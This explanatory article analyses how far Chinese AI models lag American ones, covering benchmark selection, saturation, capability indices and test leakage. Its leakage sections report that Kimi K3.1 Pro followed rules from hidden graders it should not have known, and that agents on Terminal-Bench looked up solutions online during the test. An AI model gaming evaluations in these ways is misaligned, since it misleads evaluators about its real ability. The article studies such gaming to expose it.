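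But 24 of the 35 were vision or agent tests, with 12 of each. Eight more were coding tests, and the other three tested knowledge and reasoning. None tested long context, the ability to use information spread across very long documents, even though K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once. None covered computer security, biology or chemistry either. The closest to a mathematics test was MathVision, which scaling01 did not consider a serious one.

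Mathematics was a weak spot for K3. In early results from Epoch AI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

This doesn't prove that Moonshot hid bad results, since it may have chosen the tests its customers care about. Some of the coding tests involved large projects, and scaling01 accepts that K3's coding was comparable to the American frontier models'. But a count of wins mostly reflects the categories with the most tests, and it gives a win by half a point the same weight as a win by twenty.

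### Why gaps shrink near the ceiling

Even a fair choice of tests can make models look closer than they are. Testing theory has a simple formula for this. If one measures a model's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale, the chance p that the model succeeds is

p = 1/(1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

where e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. Extra ability raises the score a lot around that point, but less and less as the score nears 100%. Arena's ratings work in the same way, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty and about 174 rating points to one unit of ability.

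Take two models with abilities of 4 and 3. They are always one unit apart, but the gap between their scores depends on the test:

| Difficulty of the tasks | Model with ability 4 | Model with ability 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 3 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 7 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

Both models succeed at nearly all the easy tasks and fail at nearly all the very hard ones, so a new test that is too difficult hides the gap between them as much as an old one that is too easy.

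Suppose that both models improve by three units, to 7 and 6. They will then score 98% and 95% on the tasks of difficulty 3. The gap has fallen from 23 points to 3, but the weaker model is still one unit behind. Anyone who followed only this benchmark would report rapid convergence. If testers then replaced it with tasks of difficulty 6, the scores would be 73% and 50% again.

Artificial Analysis has repeatedly had to replace saturated tests. When it introduced version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, the top scores fell from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat. In September it dropped GPQA-Diamond as saturated. It also doubled the weight of held-out tests to 40%.

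The change from version 4.0 to 4.1 shows how much a gap can depend on the tests. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 and GPT-5.5 a score of 60 on version 4.0. On version 4.1, K2.6 scored only 44, while Artificial Analysis described GPT-5.5 as comparable to K3, which scored 57. This suggests that the gap grew from six points to roughly ten or more. Harder tasks probably explain part of the increase, but version 4.1 also gave more weight to agent work, where K2.6 may have been weaker.

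*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed models in three periods, using different tests for each and setting the best score of each period to 100. Some of the early open models were American, so this is not quite a comparison of countries. The first period's tests were fairly simple and included school-level mathematics. By December 2024 the open model DeepSeek V3 had almost caught GPT-4o on them, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, and on the harder tests of the next period DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind o1.

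Saturation can't explain everything Cloutier and colleagues found. The new gap was much smaller than the 35.8 points at the start of the first period, and open models closed it faster. On the newest set, K3 even scored above Fable 5. The researchers still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks represent real work very well.

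### Comparing odds instead of percentages

Comparing odds partly solves this problem. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% gives odds of 1 and a score of 73% gives odds of about 2.7. Dividing the better model's odds by the weaker one's gives the odds ratio. The two models in the table have an odds ratio of 2.7 at every difficulty, because under the formula the ratio depends only on the difference in ability.

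Odds ratios make scores near the ceiling easier to interpret. In CAISI's comparison, the best and worst models on GPQA-Diamond scored 96% and 87%, an odds ratio of about 3.6. Scores of 78% and 50% have about the same odds ratio.

Comparing odds on LiveBench gives some support to the view that the gap has really narrowed. DeepSeek's 81.1 against 83.4 is an odds ratio of 1.17. If the ratio had been the same in May, when Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9%, the leading model would have had to score about 42%, and the top score is unlikely to have doubled in four months. The 15% gap from earlier in the year would have been impossible at any score. If the formula is roughly right for LiveBench, saturation alone did not produce the fall to 3%, and Chinese models really did improve more than the American leaders on those tasks, although training aimed at the test could also have helped.

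Near the ceiling, however, odds ratios depend on a handful of questions. If two models get 98 and 95 questions right out of 100, the odds ratio is 2.6. If the better model gets one more question wrong, the ratio falls to 1.7, and if it gets one more right, the ratio rises to 5.2. Faulty questions also put the real ceiling below 100%, and Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, guessing raises the bottom of the scale.

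Mixing easy and hard tasks causes a less obvious problem. Suppose half the tasks on a test have difficulty 0 and the other half have difficulty 7. The models with abilities of 4 and 3 would average 51% and 49%. Both scores are far from the ceiling, but the gap is still only about 3 points, and the odds ratio is 1.1 instead of 2.7. An index on which the best models score around 60 can therefore hide a large difference if it averages tests that nearly every model passes with tests that nearly every model fails. Checking for this requires the results on each test, and preferably on each task.

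scaling01 tried a related correction on the Artificial Analysis index, converting the scores to the logarithm of the odds. This made them fit Epoch AI's capability scale, which has no ceiling, considerably better: the average error fell by 37%. The correction did not remove the signs of catching up, however. Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of progress than the American developers. As scaling01 points out, these were the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, so some of this could be due to picking the winners.

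### What catching up would look like

To show that one model is catching up with another, a tester has to run both on the same tasks, with the same software and budget, and repeat this as new models come out. If the follower is really gaining, the percentage gap should shrink and the odds ratio should also fall toward 1.

Suppose the leader in the earlier example improves from 4 to 5 while the follower improves from 3 to 4.8. On tasks of difficulty 3, they would now score 88% and 86%. This 2-point gap is similar to the 3-point gap that saturation produced when both improved equally, but the odds ratio would be 1.2 instead of 2.7. The follower should also do nearly as well as the leader on harder tasks, where neither scores close to 100%, and on new tests that neither developer has seen.

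Kimi K3 meets part of this standard. It scored 13 points higher than K2.6 on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index, so a change of tests cannot explain the gain. It also ranked second, behind Fable 5, on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private. Its weak result on FrontierMath, however, is consistent with Moonshot having caught up in some kinds of work but not others.

The gap also depends on how fast the leading models improve. In May 2026, The Decoder wrote that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant, even though Chinese scores had been rising. In July, K3 came within three points of the leader, but three weeks later Opus 5 had roughly doubled the gap.

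## Measuring the lag in months

People often describe the gap as a length of time. Axios reported that until Kimi K3 came out, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A lag in months is easier to grasp than a 39-point gap on Arena, and saturation distorts it less if the scale is good. But converting a score into months involves several choices, and one analyst's estimates for K3 alone ranged from about six weeks to 11 months.

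### From a score to a lag

The calculation starts with a scale that can compare older and newer models. The analyst then lists the models that set a new record when they came out. On a graph, these records form a staircase, because the frontier stays flat until a better model raises it. Finally, the analyst finds when the frontier reached the follower's score. The time since then is the backward-looking lag.

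The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Suppose the follower is 6 points behind and the leader gains 12 points a year. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. If the follower also gains 12 points a year, it will reach the leader's current level in six months, but if it gains only 8, it will need nine. As scaling01 points out, people usually mean the backward-looking lag, since the forward-looking one is a forecast that depends on guesses about each side's compute, talent and rate of progress.

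The follower's score usually falls between two steps of the staircase, so one method is to give the lag as a range. Counting from the release of the American model just above that score gives the low estimate, and counting from the one just below gives the high estimate. Another method is to draw a line through each country's record-setting models and measure how many months apart the lines are. scaling01 prefers lines because they reflect the longer trend and show whether the gap is growing, but admits that they hide sudden breaks, which is a drawback when the question is whether K3 was one. Some analysts instead measure how long followers take to reach fixed scores on individual tests, as *How far behind are open models* does.

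The measured lag also depends on the date. If Chinese labs release nothing better for two months, their lag grows by two months, and it drops again when the next strong model arrives. The lag therefore looks smallest on release day, when most of the headlines appear.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can cover several years of progress. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a test that suited GPT-4 in 2023 is of little use for measuring K3. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using item response theory. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

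The ECI uses the formula for ability and difficulty from the previous section, but adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(-slope × (capability - difficulty)))

The slope determines how sharply scores rise around the 50% mark. If one model's ability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty and another's is half a unit below, they score 62% and 38% with a slope of 1, and 82% and 18% with a slope of 3. A benchmark with a steep slope therefore separates models of similar ability well, but only when their abilities are near its difficulty.

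A program adjusts its estimates of every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models rate as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks rate as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Although these ratings depend on each other, the program can work out both at once because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks.

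The formula can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a new one. A third model took both and scored 90% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, the formula puts the third model 2.2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 0.8 units below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore about 3 units harder, and the new model is about 3 units more capable than the old one. Because this comparison relies on one linking model, anything unusual about that model would distort it. If the third model had seen the old questions in training, for example, the old benchmark would look too easy and the old model too weak. Using many models and benchmarks reduces this risk but does not remove it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index and also uses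 it to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150. As a rough guide, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 5-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR when the index launched. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully 50% of the time.

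Scores on the index can change after a model's release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and 161.7 in September. That revision equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The index also reduces each model to one number, so a model strong at coding and weak at mathematics can get the same score as one with the opposite profile.

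### Chinese models' lag since 2023

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. At the time of the analysis, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

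The table continues the comparison with newer scores from a separate Epoch AI analysis of the frontier, with data from September 1, 2026. It uses the same one-point tolerance and counts the lag from the release of the latest American record-setter that the Chinese model had matched. The last column gives the distance to the best American model available that day.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American model matched | Lag | Distance |
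|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini | 4.3 months | 3.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 months | 4.2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro | 7.6 months | 6.9 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro | 6.4 months | 7.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 months | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 months | 5.2 points |

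The lag has fallen since January 2026, but it was shorter in January 2025, with R1. Most of the scores are uncertain by about two points in either direction, so small differences between rows mean little.

All these lags are measured on release days, so it would be misleading to compare K3's 5.3 months with the seven-month average, which includes the waits between releases. The day before K3 came out, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max and the lag was 7.9 months. K3 cut it to 5.3 months. By September 1, no Chinese model had scored higher than K3, and the lag was back up to 6.8 months.

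Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months (3.5 in the more detailed calculation, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and the average gap at 7 points. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points since the start of the year.

These lags are shorter than the Chinese ones, partly because not all open models are Chinese. Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from the American company Meta, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch AI also used a more generous definition of catching up. For the 2026 figure, it resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. An open model had caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these trials, even if it was probably somewhat worse. If Epoch AI had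 required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months instead of four.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

scaling01 calculated K3's lag in several ways in the days after its release:

| Scale | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Neighboring models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI | Neighboring models | 4.4–5.3 months |
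| Preliminary ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI | Forecast for matching Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. Interpolating between their scores gives a lag of about 1.5 months. The trend lines give a lag nearly twice as long because K3 scored well above the line for earlier Chinese models. scaling01 thought that only later releases could show whether K3 was a real break from the trend or an outlier.

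On the ECI, K3 ranked next to GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early February and early March. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 first estimated one of 158.3 from the Artificial Analysis result. scaling01 then calculated a lower score, 155.5, directly from individual test results from Epoch AI and Moonshot. K3's weakness in mathematics probably helps explain the difference, because the calculation included FrontierMath, while agent tasks and short coding problems made up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index.

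K3's own results are only part of the explanation, though. In Epoch AI's September data, K3 (157.3) is almost level with Opus 4.8 (157.7), just as it was on the Artificial Analysis index. But on the ECI, Opus 4.8 was itself well behind the frontier when it came out, because GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.4, had already passed that level in March. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, K3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its lag shrinks to between 2.8 and 4.4 months. The lag therefore depends quite heavily on whether the frontier includes the most expensive version of each model.

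The difference between the 5.3-month and 6.1-month lags on the ECI probably comes from the gap between two American releases. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, scored slightly below K3's preliminary result, and no better American model came out until GPT-5.3 Codex in February. The staircase of best American scores stays flat for those eight weeks while a trend line keeps rising, so the line reaches K3's level earlier, which gives the longer lag. Epoch AI's September trend line reached that level in late December.

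K3's score has since risen from 155.5 to 157.3. It still falls between the same two models, so the range is still 4.4 to 5.3 months, but interpolating between them now gives 4.9 months instead of 5.3. The range makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it reflects only the two models' dates and ignores uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. K3 would be 7.1 to 7.9 months behind at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 to 4.4 months behind at the top. These figures are a rough guide, since the American scores are uncertain too and some errors move all the models' scores together.

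The 11-month lag is a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, for selected organizations only. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, but scaling01 converted results from Anthropic's own version of the index into a score of about 161. The Chinese trend line is projected to reach 161 on March 7, 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. More than three of those months had passed when K3 came out.

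This lag is longer mainly because Mythos Preview was 5.5 points above K3's preliminary score, and scaling01 expected Chinese models to take nearly eight months to make up the difference. Moonshot's own trend is steeper, at 13.8 points a year, and reaches 161 in late December 2026. Z.ai's trend reaches it about a week later. Those dates imply lags of 8.6 and 8.8 months.

Past catch-ups suggest that the shorter forecasts are more plausible. In Epoch AI's September data, Chinese models passed o3 after 9.4 months, GPT-5 after 8.0 and GPT-5.2 Pro after 7.1, so an 11-month wait would be longer than any of these. However, scaling01's lines for the two countries never cross on the ECI, but on the Artificial Analysis index Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. Such different forecasts from the same analyst are a good reason not to rely on either.

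The September data also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that model had reached 161 on the ECI at its release on October 23, it would have matched Mythos Preview after 6.5 months, sooner than scaling01's central forecasts. It scored between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests another short lag, but K3 also had a much shorter lag on that index than on the ECI.

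### The same lag can mean a larger distance

Mowshowitz points out that a month now represents more progress than it used to. Multiplying the lag by the frontier's rate of progress gives the gap in points. If the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 9 points. At 25 points a year, the same lag is a gap of about 15 points.

Both speeds are realistic. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. At the slower pace, seven months of progress amounted to only 3.5 points. The figure of 25 is scaling01's estimate for Anthropic alone, and it falls to 18 without Mythos Preview.

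When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. That may not hold for newer models, but if it does, a leader 9 points ahead can handle tasks about three and a half times as long as the follower can, and a leader 15 points ahead can handle tasks eight times as long. These figures give some idea of how much the gap in task length can change while the lag in months stays constant.

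Between Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Qwen3.7-Max in May, China's lag fell from 7.6 months to 6.0, but its gap in points grew from 6.9 to 8.2. American labs were moving unusually fast, gaining 6.6 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, or about 18 points a year. China therefore appeared to be catching up when measured in months but falling behind when measured in points. Both measures improved for China with K3, so its release is better evidence of catching up than the earlier ones. Even so, K3 was further behind the frontier in points than R1 had been 18 months before.

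A lag in months is more useful for estimating how soon China will have a capability that American labs have now, such as finding software flaws, while a gap in points is better for judging how much stronger American models are at a given moment. A supporter of chip controls could accept that the lag is short and still cite the gap in points as evidence, but would then have to accept K3's smaller gap as evidence for the other side.

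### Models that labs hold back

All the lags so far are measured from release dates, but labs have their models before the public does. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's employees could use a version of the model starting on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch, though scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the final version. Counting from February would lengthen the forecast of 11 months to more than 12.

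For backward-looking lags, the important thing is the difference between the two countries' delays:

lag in development = lag in releases + American delay - Chinese delay

If American and Chinese labs both wait two months before releasing a model, the delays cancel out. But if American labs wait two months and Chinese labs wait two weeks, a measured lag of five months is really about six and a half. scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, and that this could add about a month to the gap.

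Labs hold some models back for longer or never release them. Mythos Preview went only to selected organizations, and Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model fell short in alignment tests. Epoch AI warns that its comparison of open and closed models may understate the true gap because leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models and the index includes only models with enough public results.

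Leaving out Mythos Preview made little difference on the ECI, however. Including it does not change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3's neighbors scored well below Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7 in the September data, 16 days after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. If the estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview is about right, a public model had matched it by April 23, two months after Anthropic's staff first had access. Mythos Preview may have been further ahead in particular skills, such as hacking, that a general index does not show separately.

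scaling01 made a bolder claim about the models that were still unreleased in July. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training by then, and if the labs had released them, scaling01 argued, nobody would have been talking about China catching up. The October results on the Artificial Analysis index partly support this, since K3 was nine points below both models. But K3.1 Pro was already ahead of them that month. If the American models really were finished in July, Moonshot needed about three months to pass them on that index.

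Chinese labs have unreleased models too, if only for the weeks between the end of training and the launch. Without dates for when Moonshot or DeepSeek first had a working version of each model, outsiders cannot work out how long the Chinese labs take to release them. Moonshot at least had good reasons to show its best work quickly. After K3's success, it told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Mowshowitz.

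For open-weight models, the measured lag also depends on which release date an analyst uses. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so counting from the weights' release would add 11 days to K3's lag.

The release dates therefore probably understate the American lead, perhaps by a month or two. That would be a large correction to the 1.5-month lag on the Artificial Analysis index, but it matters less for the ECI estimates, because the choice of American models and the uncertainty in K3's score can each shift those estimates by as much.

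## Test-set leakage and training to the test

Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones are based on test scores. If Chinese models score above their real ability and American ones don't, the true lag is longer than the estimate. People who doubt the Chinese scores usually suspect that test questions got into the training data or that developers tuned their models to well-known tests. Both problems occur with American models as well as Chinese ones.

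### Four ways to get an inflated score

In the most obvious form of leakage, the training data contains exact test items. A model can also train on paraphrased items, since blog posts and teaching materials often restate benchmark questions. Developers try to remove test questions by searching the training data for identical runs of words, but this misses paraphrases, as Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) point out in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*.

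Developers can also train models on tasks of the same type as a benchmark's. They might generate similar problems, practice the benchmark's answer format or guess what its graders reward. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases in which the test's own examples enter the training data. A developer can also try many versions or settings of a model and publish only the best result.

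Only deliberate training on test items, exact or paraphrased, is plainly cheating. Accidental leakage isn't cheating, but it makes the score just as unreliable. Training on similar tasks is ordinary and becomes misleading only if the gains don't carry over to other work of the same kind. Every developer also compares several versions of a model before a release, which becomes a problem when it doesn't disclose how many it tried.

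On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, some agents found the solutions on the internet during the test. Under the rules in the benchmark's *Leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt that exploits such a loophole scores zero, while cheating gets the whole submission removed.

### How leakage changes the gap

Suppose that a share L of a test's questions has leaked and that a model gets all of these right. If it would answer a share p of the questions correctly without help, and the leaked questions are no harder than the rest, then

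score = L + (1 - L) × p

The table applies this to two models that would score 73% and 50% on a clean test, with 20% of the questions leaked.

| Models that have seen the leaked questions | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Both | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| Only the weaker | 73% | 60% | 13 points |
| Only the stronger | 78% | 50% | 28 points |

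If both models have seen the same fifth of the questions and always get them right, the stronger model stays ahead but the gap shrinks by a fifth. Like saturated questions, the leaked ones no longer separate the models. If one model has seen more of the questions than the other, the distortion is larger and can either widen or narrow the gap.

Comparisons between close scores are especially sensitive to leakage. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed the best model on LiveBench by 2.3 points. As an illustration, if a tenth of the questions had leaked to DeepSeek's model alone, its score without the leak would have been 79.0 instead of 81.1, and the gap would have been 4.4 points.

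### New questions and half-finished ones

One way to detect leakage is to write a new test with questions of the same kind and difficulty as an existing one. A model that understands the material should do equally well on both. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' results on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and GSM1k, a new set written to match it. It reports that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The drops tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems, which suggests that leakage was part of the cause. But the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected model families could solve many of the new problems.

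Testers can also show a model the first part of a question and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), testing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Given only the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

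Wu and colleagues then used problems published after Qwen2.5 came out. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, neither model completed any of the questions, and Qwen answered only 2% correctly from the partial text. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition with new problems every year, Qwen completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. Not every old test had leaked, however. Qwen completed 0.4% of the problems in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

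In earlier studies, researchers trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, and the models still improved on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues got the same result with Qwen but not with Llama. They then generated new arithmetic problems by computer, and on these Qwen improved reliably only when the rewards were correct. They concluded that the random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorized.

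Wu and colleagues thought Qwen was better than Llama at mathematics, even on problems that had not leaked into its training data. Qwen's MATH-500 score was a poor measure of its ability, but a model that has memorized a test can still be stronger than one that hasn't.

### Leakage in newer Chinese models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, used a stricter version of the completion test on four Chinese base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the programming test HumanEval.

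The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in its input. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Original average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
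| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last, and its HumanEval score drops from 100% to under 4%. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the method misses paraphrased questions and training material that a model didn't reproduce, so a low leakage figure doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

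These results matter less for the headline gap than they might seem to. Baidu's model is not the Chinese model people compare with Claude or GPT, and most of the tests are old. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists several well-known ones, including MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, as legacy tests that no longer count toward its index.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades an agent's work with tests that the agent can't see. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, K3, never did. When the researchers changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the rule.

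*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment. K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), compared with 1 of 63 for K3. In a separate test, the start of the model's reasoning was written for it and it was made to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro gave such rules for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying how high or low the voices could go, yet K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. An AI judge counted the matches, so some may be wrong, but it would be hard to get four specific vocal ranges right by luck.

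*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. The rules therefore probably entered the model during the later training, though nobody has shown how, or whether Moonshot knew.

The effect on K3.1 Pro's ranking is probably modest. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the current Artificial Analysis index. If the model passed 14.3% of the tasks only because it used the hidden rules, its index score would be about 1.4 points too high. That is small compared with the 11 to 12 points that separated it from the top closed models in December, but it would matter between models with similar scores. The effect could be larger if the model also used hidden rules without mentioning them.

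Another method is to alter a familiar task and see whether the model adapts. MaxxBench does this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming test whose makers, according to Epoch AI, wrote the tasks from scratch to limit leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove overfitting. Testing American models under the same conditions would help, but the experiment included none.

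### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

The best evidence of leakage in American models comes from OpenAI. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Its 500 programming problems are based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

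OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the code, and others checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. If none of the flawed problems can be solved fairly, the real maximum score is about 84%, only three points above the top score at the time, which would have left little room for a gap to show between the best models.

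OpenAI also found leakage. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number.

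GPT-5 had access to the answers when it wrote its questions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used a second AI judge to check for this and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The method shows that leakage occurred but doesn't measure how many points each model gained from it. OpenAI also didn't include Chinese models.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new test's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top model must have passed about a third of the broken tasks even if it solved all the sound ones. This is possible partly because some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives results for the older benchmark but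 labels it "Flawed".

### Private versions and privileged access

American companies have also had advantages that don't require leaked questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found more than a dozen unannounced versions of Meta's models on Arena, under code names such as "kronus" and "polus". When asked, the models identified themselves as Llama or as trained by Meta.

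Testing many versions can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company enters 10 equally good versions, and random variation in the votes typically shifts each one's rating by about 10 points. The highest-rated version will be rated about 15 points too high on average. By comparison, OpenAI's o1 led DeepSeek R1 by only 5 points on Arena in February 2025. New votes after the release would gradually remove this error, but Meta could still benefit from choosing the version whose style voters liked best.

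OpenAI had a different advantage on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. It funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, after OpenAI announced a record score for o3. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI kept some of them back as a check. But even without training on the problems, a developer with access to them can use them to track its progress while building a model. Any benefit to OpenAI would make Chinese models look worse by comparison. Kimi K3's weak FrontierMath result, for example, put it behind an OpenAI model.

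Companies can also choose flattering settings. In September 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within a week. Marie (2026) notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that, by the published results alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would have been the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. He didn't believe this ranking; the companies had published so little about their instructions, tools and methods that their scores were hard to compare.

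### Is leakage worse in Chinese models?

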